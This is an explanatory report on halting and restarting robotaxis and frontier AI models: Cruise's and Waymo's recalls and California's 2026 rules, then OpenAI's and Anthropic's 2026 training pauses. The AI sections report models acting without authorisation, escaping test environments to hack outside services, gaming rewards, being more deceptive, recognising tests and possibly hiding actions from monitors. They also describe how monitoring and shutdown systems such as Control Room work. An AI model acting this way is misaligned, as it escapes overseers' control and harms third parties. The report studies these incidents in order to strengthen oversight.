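UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a lane on motorway-type roads while a driver remains available to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must turn on its hazard lights, slow down and stop. The original version had the car stop in its lane, but a 2022 amendment permits lane changes, which can let it reach a safer place.

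The regulation is stricter about restarting. After such a stop, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver can switch the automated system back on only after restarting the engine. This resembles the separate reset and start of factory machinery. However, it requires somebody in the driving seat, so it would not work for an empty robotaxi.

The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation that would include driverless vehicles. The draft requires manufacturers to operate a safety management system, monitor vehicles in service and support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A robotaxi fleet's safety case could cover the loss of a city's entire network or a surge in requests for help.

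The new regulation would not automatically bind Waymo or Baidu at home. The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 agreement under which countries apply UN Regulations. Both belong to a separate agreement on global technical regulations, but each would have to write any such regulation into its own law for it to take effect there.

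## Permission to drive again: Cruise and Waymo in California

A robotaxi that stays stopped may delay an ambulance, but one that moves too soon can injure someone directly. A company can make a similar mistake by returning its whole fleet to service before correcting the software. California has dealt with both problems, first at Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, and later at Waymo. The companies and the state halted the cars because of how they had driven, not because oversight was lost, so these cases are relevant to restarting but not to what a car should do when its link fails.

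### What the Cruise car inferred

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that the car moved a second time because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software tried to take the car out of traffic, when it should have kept the car still after running into a person.

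One of the car's side cameras had a view of the woman's lower legs. According to Exponent, the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before moving it. The Cruise software could move the car without first locating the woman, so losing track of her had the same effect as her walking away.

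In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep a car still after a collision like this one. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that the old software might cause a similar crash with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Few test programmes would find a fault that rare, but a large fleet eventually would. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A fleet with Cruise's fault would average between 0.6 and six such crashes over that distance.

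The Cruise crash shows that robotaxis need a separate check before pulling over, which is what people who object to them stopping in live lanes usually want them to do. A car that has just hit something may not have detected what is beneath it.

### Stops that ended too early at Waymo

Two of Waymo's recalls concern cars that stopped correctly and then set off too soon. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a car enthusiasts' site, but *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that the car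 followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of him. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

The other recall dates from December 2025. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Factory engineers prevent this kind of error by latching the stop. A car that latched an officer's signal would wait until somebody waved it on. Because the officer might leave, the car would also need another way to end the stop, such as a remote worker who checks the intersection on camera. That would create more requests of the kind that overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the San Francisco power cut. A school bus is easier, because the car can watch for the lights to go off and the arm to fold in, and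 can keep waiting if a lorry blocks its view.

### How Cruise lost its permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may operate and on which roads. It was already concerned about Cruise before the crash. In August 2023, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit, so it got Cruise to agree voluntarily to cut its fleet by half. This roughly halved the chance of someone encountering a rare fault on a given day, but every remaining car still had the fault.

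On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. The California State Assembly calls this a revocation. The DMV considered the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting a crash by showing officials a video that ended before the car dragged a pedestrian.

Cruise replied that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to show all of it, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it properly. Employees had also failed to tell the officials about the dragging. Because Cruise paid for the investigation, the findings are weak evidence about its motives. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors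 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

Cruise corrected its collision software about five weeks after the crash, but it never regained permission to operate without a driver. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi service, although the Assembly's paper dates the announcement to October. Engineers could repair the software without the DMV's trust, but to approve a restart, the DMV would have had to rely on information from a company it had accused of misleading it.

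### California's rules of 28 April 2026

The DMV's new rules give it intermediate powers like those it had to negotiate with Cruise. It can now impose partial restrictions, which the California State Assembly lists:

- fewer cars in a given area
- a smaller operational design domain, for example by excluding a type of road or weather
- shorter operating hours
- a test driver or support worker on board under certain conditions.

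A company that wants a restriction lifted must submit data describing how it has addressed the deficiencies that led to the restriction. As the Assembly's paper describes the rule, it sets no minimum amount of data and does not require an independent tester.

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the fault. The only other company the DMV had acted against was Pony.AI, whose test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding error for an error in the car's location and switch off the driving system. In effect, a monitor caused a nuisance stop. Pony.AI corrected the code in the three affected cars, and NHTSA accepted the correction. The DMV later let the company drive again with a safety driver. Engineers can check a correction like this by feeding the same rounding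 errors into the new code, but it is much harder to show that a car will recognise any arrangement of cones a road crew might put out.

The rules also change what companies must report. Until April, a company testing its cars reported each "disengagement", meaning each time the automated system failed or someone had to switch it off. Companies must now report every "vehicle immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely. The new requirement covers cars in commercial service as well as cars being tested.

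Each report must give the road's speed limit, how many minutes the car was stationary and how people tried to move it. It must also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. San Francisco had asked for much of this after the power cut. But the definition excludes a car that eventually drives on by itself, so at most about 63 of the 1,593 long stops that night would have required a report.

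It also excludes a car that drives into closed lanes without stopping. Companies must report crashes separately, but such a car may not hit anything. Police officers can issue a "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic violation, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. Officers don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California State Assembly points out that it is unclear how officers could confirm that the company had forwarded the notice. The violation itself also carries no specified penalty. It is surprising that the DMV depends on companies to forward notices against themselves after the dispute over Cruise's video.

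Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency services on a dedicated line within 30 seconds, with staff who can assess the car's situation. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car and bring it to a controlled stop. Emergency officials can also send a company the electronic boundary of an area for its cars to avoid.

Finally, companies must complete a minimum number of test miles before they can move to the next permit:

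| Vehicle class | Miles with a test driver | Further miles without a driver before commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed vehicles (under 25 mph) | 10,000 | No separate figure listed |
| Vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 50,000 | No separate figure listed |
| Heavier vehicles | 500,000, including 100,000 in California | 500,000, including 100,000 in California |

These minimums would apply to a new competitor but not to Waymo, which already has a permit for commercial service. A company that wants a restriction lifted does not have to complete a minimum mileage.

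### The freeway pause of May and the restart in June

Waymo's robotaxis started driving on freeways in November 2025, first in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains information Waymo submitted, describes 13 incidents in spring 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its operations handled closures.

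On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Elliot Slade, a passenger, posted a video of a ride that week and wrote that his car accelerated to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it (quoted in SFist, 2026). The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

Waymo says the incidents may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or because it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These errors need different fixes. Training a network on more pictures of cones may help it recognise a closed lane, but it won't help if the software already recognises that the lane is closed and enters it to avoid something else.

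All 13 incidents happened on only three days. If one car mishandles a closure, the next will probably do the same, because they run the same software. Waymo therefore had fewer different situations to learn from than the number of cars suggests. For the same reason, the first car's mistake should trigger a warning to the rest, which Waymo could send over the links it uses for remote assistance.

Waymo's Field Safety Committee paused freeway driving on 19 May until engineers had identified and addressed the causes. Its Safety Board requested more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. The first version of the report that NHTSA published, dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, with an update to follow once Waymo had deployed it.

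The amended report of 2 July describes several corrections. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority over other hazards. A car that detects it may be in a construction zone now slows down, which reduces the danger if the software recognises the closure too late to stay out. It also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one.

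Waymo started installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June after a 37-day pause, and finished the installation on 29 June. The NHTSA report gives these exact dates, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and other accounts place the restart in July. Waymo may have sent only updated cars back to the freeways at first, which would explain how it could resume before finishing the installation.

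### Eleven more incidents and a state ban

After the correction, Waymo cars again entered closed freeway lanes, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Rivers (2026) reports these figures from Waymo's recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 6 November, between the two sets of incidents, Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls it a software update, while Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes a change to the cars' scope of operation. The stated aim was to send cars past fewer closures, which would not necessarily make them better at handling a closure. Three cars drove through coned-off lanes three days later.

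The DMV described the incidents slightly differently. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, another car tried to pass highway police running a rolling road block in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

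Three cars may have entered a closure on 5 November and three others on 9 November, in which case the first group would be among the eight that Waymo counted. If there was only one group, the date matters because an incident on 5 November would have come before Waymo's latest change and could not show that the change had failed.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets the same day but kept operating on city streets, where it provides more than half a million trips a week. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend the whole permit or ask Waymo to withdraw from freeways.

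Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where people direct traffic. Rivers reports that each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 cars, including those with its newer sixth-generation system. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes. Its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

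That removes the hazard on freeways, but a ban by road type can be hard to follow. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it onto a detour that leads to a highway it may not use. A human driver could explain the problem to the officer, but a driverless car would probably have to stop and call a remote worker.

### Who judges the correction

The NHTSA recall report lists only Waymo's own Field Safety Committee and Safety Board as reviewers before the June restart. In the United States, the manufacturer normally chooses the recall remedy and the regulator investigates if it has doubts, so a recall does not by itself show federal approval of the remedy. In a letter about the June recall, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged Waymo's notification and asked the company to check that the published details were correct.

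It is unclear whether California, or anyone else independent of Waymo, reviewed the correction before 25 June. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened "despite a prior restriction" and after Waymo had taken corrective actions in response to the May incidents. If the DMV had imposed that restriction, it may have examined some evidence before Waymo resumed. If the phrase refers to Waymo's own limits on freeway driving, Waymo alone may have decided that it was ready to resume.

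The school bus recall shows the risk of relying on a company's own assessment. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the software update from late 2025 had worked. The investigation covers nearly 3,000 cars, and The Straits Times reports that most violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the update. NHTSA can respond to such a pattern only after the cars have driven past more stopped buses.

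The DMV will decide whether to lift the present ban after reviewing Waymo's evidence. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV has not announced how many closures the cars must handle correctly or what failure rate it would accept. Outside California, Waymo suspended freeway rides voluntarily and could resume them without the DMV's agreement.

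The DMV approves each company's operational design domain, and the Public Utilities Commission approves its passenger safety plan. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* asked the commission to approve an updated plan for an expanded domain that the DMV had approved in November 2025. Neither approval replaces testing whether a particular software correction works.

### What an effective correction would look like

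Counting days without an incident could easily mislead as a test of improvement. Waymo had incidents on three of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May 2026, or about one every 13 days. If such days occurred at random and nothing had improved, a run of 38 days without an incident would still have a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Waymo would therefore need more than five weeks of normal freeway driving without an incident to be reasonably confident of an improvement. This estimate is rough because the 38-day period was chosen to start and end with an incident.

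Waymo could not have collected this evidence before the June restart because its driverless cars had stopped carrying passengers on freeways. It had to rely on simulation, recorded incidents, or driving with a specialist behind the wheel.

Waymo's recall documents count the later incidents from 1 October. If there were none in the 98 days between the restart and that date, the June correction would have passed the 38-day test comfortably and then failed eight times in just over five weeks. One possible explanation is that Waymo's cars encountered more closures, or different kinds, after the company expanded its service area in California in August and started using freeways in Austin in September. Without the number of freeway miles and closures in each period, outsiders cannot tell whether the June software reduced the rate of errors.

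For a more direct test, engineers could replay the sensor recordings from all 24 incidents through the new software and check that it keeps the car out of the closed lane. The software should pass, since they would have had those recordings while writing the correction. They would learn more from closures they had not used in development, with cones in unusual positions, missing signs or workers close to the traffic. If the DMV or an independent tester chose these closures, Waymo could not tailor its software to the test.

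Replay also works only until the new software steers differently from the old, because the recorded images then no longer show what the car would see. Engineers would have to simulate the rest of the scene or repeat it on a test track. Police road blocks are especially difficult to replay because the officers react to what the robotaxi does.

Supervised driving on freeways would help, and Waymo told the Associated Press that it was continuing such tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Engadget reports that it may do this outside California. The state's order concerns driverless vehicles, so it may allow tests with a person at the wheel, but published descriptions differ, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes a ban on any freeway testing. If that is right, Waymo will have to use evidence from elsewhere to show that it can handle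 California's construction zones and traffic breaks.

Advance information about closures can reduce the number of difficult encounters, but cars still need to recognise closures themselves. Infobae notes that robotaxis depend on detailed maps, which can stop matching the road when a crew suddenly changes the layout. Emergency closures have no schedule. A company that relies on advance information should therefore also test what its cars do when that information is missing or wrong.

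### Waymo's safety record and the case against it

Waymo's main reply is that its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Rivers reports the company's claim that they are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. Waymo describes the November recalls as "standard steps" in testing and refining its technology as it expands. It also stresses that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

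Other evidence partly supports this. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road. According to the California State Assembly, the federal data since 2021 include 218 crashes with injuries, of which seven were serious, and two deaths across all companies.

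However, an average crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving, so it could remain excellent even if the cars handled a rare situation badly. The 11 closed-lane entries without a collision also do not show that the next one would be harmless. Even if every entry were independent, the result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a collision rate of almost one in four. Several cars entered the same closures, so the entries were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still.

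Road workers are most at risk, because they may be standing in a lane they believe is closed. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who usually rely on eye contact with drivers to avoid accidents. Hogan thinks a Waymo would probably avoid hitting anybody, but he accepts that even a small chance of a robotaxi driving on a closed road justified the pause.

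A freeway ban could also put people at risk. If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis will be less safe, and some longer trips will move onto streets with more pedestrians. Waymo's 95 per cent figure is not specific to freeways, so it does not show whether its cars are safer there. The company could make a stronger case by publishing how often its cars crash and enter closed lanes per freeway mile, before and after each software update, alongside comparable figures for human drivers.

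## AI agents paused and resumed in 2026

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment system. It can act through almost any software it can reach, whereas a robotaxi can act only through its car. It counts as a learned controller because training determines which action it takes next. Monitoring programs and people supervise it by reviewing records of its reasoning and actions.

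During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted work on some of their most capable models and later resumed it. Most of the halts followed unauthorised actions, sometimes in places that the companies' monitoring did not fully cover. None began with a broken link or a failed monitor, so the pauses are better evidence about restarting than about responding to lost oversight.

### Three pauses at OpenAI

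The first pause concerned a model built to work unattended for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions during limited use by staff. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI withdrew staff access but continued to train and test the model. OpenAI gives no dates for the pause, but it restored limited access several weeks before publishing the account on 20 July.

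Before resuming the model, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a series of harmless-looking steps can have a forbidden result. Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that action as more severe.

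The second pause came after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company then assessed each workload separately before resuming it.

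OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because early evidence suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities. Smaller-scale training and evaluations went ahead while the largest planned run was on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Some small experimental runs were still on hold as of 1 September.

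The new requirements included stronger isolation and monitoring of all training and evaluation in which capable models use tools. OpenAI later replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI had designed the monitoring with that attack in mind.

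In the third pause, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error on 20 September. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, so oversight was working even though the barrier around the model had failed.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI used some agents to attack its own research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and cut the training environment off from the internet.

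Some news reports, such as WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), treat this pause and OpenAI's decision to shelve another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as one event. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. The company withheld it because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Ending the training pause therefore did not clear it for release.

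### A rollback, a freeze and a staged restart at Anthropic

In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. The company also changed the training tasks to keep the model from learning the same habit again. Restoring a checkpoint has an advantage over retraining a faulty model until the fault seems to have gone, because existing evidence about the checkpoint still applies to it.

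In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments, which contain the tasks a model practises on and the rules for scoring it, for about a month. Engineers had been producing environments faster than the company could check them. Anthropic rebuilt its review process and required every corrected environment to be re-certified before it entered another training run. Reviewers flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after correction. This is the most explicit re-certification among the 2026 pauses, but it covered the training material, not the resulting model.

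The summer pauses followed three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic paused outside cyber-security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, but not lower-risk ones.

Before resuming its own evaluations, Anthropic installed a classifier to detect escape attempts and moved high-risk tests into stronger isolation. It also searched recent records for earlier escapes. Outside evaluators had to adopt practices such as checking the isolation before every evaluation, stating what the model may access, and monitoring it continuously. By 31 August, internal and outside evaluations and most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review,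 and others for a newer classifier.

Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks but said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### A safe state for a software agent

An agent's work can continue after the model stops producing output. A program the agent started may still be running, and a payment it sent may still be on its way. A fail-safe halt therefore has to prevent new tool calls, withdraw the agent's credentials, end its running processes and leave unfinished transactions consistent.

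The companies' published mechanisms deal mainly with tool calls. When Anthropic's classifier flags an escape attempt, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's monitor can pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding agent, and ask the user to review the action before continuing. If a customer's own software is running the model, the task stops instead.

When a paused agent asks the user whether to resume, the user's role is like that of a factory operator resetting a stopped machine. The operator can look through the fence and see whether anyone is inside, but the user may not understand why an action is dangerous and usually wants the task finished. Anthropic found that even its specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms.

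Credentials are the passwords, keys and temporary tokens that let an agent use other systems. If the agent has copied a key into a script, the script can keep using it after the model stops. Operators can cancel the key, or issue tokens that expire quickly. A token that lasts an hour and cannot be cancelled leaves up to an hour of access. Operators also need a list of the processes each agent has started, so they can end those processes without shutting down other people's work.

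Transactions are harder to pause safely. Within one database, software can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent stops halfway, the database undoes the partial work. A task that spans several companies has no such protection.

Suppose a monitor halts an agent that is moving a traveller to a later flight, just after it has cancelled the old seat and sent payment for the new one. The traveller may now have no seat, and nobody knows whether the payment went through. Sending the payment again could charge the traveller twice, much as an insulin algorithm could repeat a dose after losing contact with the pump.

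A simple hand-written program could look up the payment by its unique reference number, then complete the booking or request a refund. It would need its own credentials, limited to those operations, because the agent's credentials no longer work. This program is the agent's fallback controller, and engineers have to test it before the agent starts. If it cannot resolve the booking, it should leave a full record for a person.

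### When the monitor is unavailable

A monitor can fail while the agent it watches is working normally. The operator can then let the agent continue unmonitored (failing open) or block its actions until the monitor works again (failing closed).

OpenAI can stop its research models through a central system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the software running a model needs approval from Control Room before returning an answer, and is denied it if someone has stopped the task. If Control Room fails because of a fault or an attack, every model request is blocked until it recovers. OpenAI had applied this rule to research on its most capable models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research task having its own off switch, as IT之家's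 *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes.

A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores each permission briefly instead of requesting it every time. OpenAI wants to reduce this delay to zero, but stored permissions may also let work continue through a very short Control Room failure. Choosing how long to store them is similar to setting a watchdog timeout.

Detecting a problem and deciding what to do usually take much longer than stopping the agent. Under the procedure it described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false, they were expected to pause the work. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 360 calls in that hour, but only three or four in 35 seconds. Anthropic's classifier avoids this delay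 for the actions it recognises, because it checks them before they run.

Failing closed interrupts legitimate work, and long tasks suffer most. Suppose the monitor fails at random once every 30 days on average. A two-hour task then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of interruption, while a three-day task has a chance of

1 − e^(−3/30) ≈ 9.5 per cent.

Saving progress regularly reduces the work lost when agents are stopped, but a central monitor still stops every agent at once, just as a network failure can stop a whole robotaxi fleet. False alarms add to the disruption. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cyber-security.

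For some agents, blocking every action would be dangerous. An agent defending a hospital's network might be cutting off an intruder when its monitor fails. Its operator could allow a short list of defensive actions and block everything else. An office agent could keep reading documents but not send messages or payments.

In September, OpenAI proposed that a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

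### A safety case as a restart condition

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, the structured arguments that the draft UN regulation would require from vehicle manufacturers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

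OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover later use of a model by staff or customers.

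The guidelines deal with the model's behaviour, its containment, monitoring and the response to alerts. The table arranges them as four claims and applies each to an incident like the one on 20 September:

| Claim | Evidence before a run | What the incident changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt forbidden actions | Training tasks checked for exploitable scoring, and limits on how far the model recognises tests | The attempt counts against the claim, so the model needs new tests |
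| The model could not get out if it tried | Attacks on the environment by versions of the model itself | The claim was false, so engineers must repair the environment and repeat the attacks |
| Monitors would detect an attempt in time | Live monitoring that misses few incidents, with records nobody can alter | Detection within 15 minutes supports the claim, but less obvious actions need testing too |
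| Somebody would stop the run | Alerts to a person on call, and an automatic pause | A response in three minutes supports the claim, but says little about several alerts at once |

If the safety case were a condition for restarting, it would lose its approval as soon as an incident disproved one of its claims. The run would stay halted until engineers had replaced the failed evidence and reviewers had accepted the new argument. Engineers could reuse any evidence the incident did not affect. Control Room could enforce the condition, because OpenAI already requires an approved safety justification for every task in which a model acts as an agent.

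The corrections reported before the October restart concern containment, monitoring and shutdown. They make it harder for a model to escape but do not make it less likely to try. This is partly deliberate, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's behaviour. Isolation and monitoring are a reasonable basis for restarting a contained research model, but not for giving the model access to customers' systems.

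### Should the developer decide alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to resume. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The September guidelines would also give several senior managers a veto over each training run. This would make it harder for one manager to push a run through, but all the managers with a veto would still work for the company that wants the model.

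The developer knows its systems best and can correct them quickly. An outside evaluator would need time to learn how the systems work, and access to sensitive models and security details. Outside testing also carries risks. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, a third party's misconfigured environment gave Claude access to the internet. If companies needed outside permission to end every voluntary pause, they might hesitate to pause at all.

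Evaluators also have no agreed test to apply. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told WBOI that there is no settled science of developing AI safely. She also questioned whether companies under pressure from competitors would weigh the risks as the public would want. OpenAI acknowledges that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

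METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system that the company had missed. One could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR but resumed most of its work without waiting for the result.

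A workable compromise, similar to California's partial restrictions on robotaxis, would let the developer restart small, isolated runs without outside approval. An outside evaluator would verify the specific corrections, within a fixed time, before the largest runs resumed or the model gained wider access. This would give the evaluator a definite question to answer, even without a general science of AI safety.

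Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

### Copies and models that recognise a test

Cutting power to a robot arm stops it, but ending one session of a model leaves any other copies running, because a model is a file of weights that can run on many computers at once. OpenAI continuously checks for models running outside Control Room, and Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Neither measure would cover a copy on someone else's computers.

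An agent's output can also spread before anyone halts the agent. When OpenAI's long-running model published its results without permission, the company quickly closed the submission, but several people and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had already used the method in their own work. Within a company, a faulty model may have generated training data for other models or graded their answers. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for a way to trace these uses so engineers can remove their effects.

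Testing before a restart is also less reliable for a model than for a car's brakes, because a model may detect signs of a test and behave differently. OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a difficult task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests when run without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but Astra could also have avoided the attacks because it recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend blocking a run if the model recognises tests too often.

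Models can also mistake a real setting for a test. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, evaluators had told Claude that its environment was simulated. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that they had reached the real internet. A model that behaves well in a realistic test could still behave badly in a real setting that looks like a test, so a restart decision needs evidence from monitored use as well as from tests.

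If training rewards a model more when its monitor flags nothing, the model may learn to hide its actions instead of changing them. Anthropic modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid encouraging this, and OpenAI recommends never showing automated graders the model's step-by-step reasoning. A factory gate switch needs no such precaution because the robot arm does not learn from the times the switch stops it.

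## What re-certification costs and how the cost is cut

Before restarting a halted system, an operator needs evidence that the system is fit to run, and gathering it takes time and money. An operator can confirm within seconds that a radio link has returned, but showing that a corrected neural network will rarely make a dangerous mistake can take years of testing. Engineers and regulators therefore look for ways to test less or reuse earlier results.

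### What the operator pays for

The operator pays for test time on a road, a track or a computer cluster. It also pays engineers to find and correct the cause of the halt and update the safety case. Outside assessors and regulators may charge for reviewing the result, and the operator earns nothing from the halted system in the meantime.

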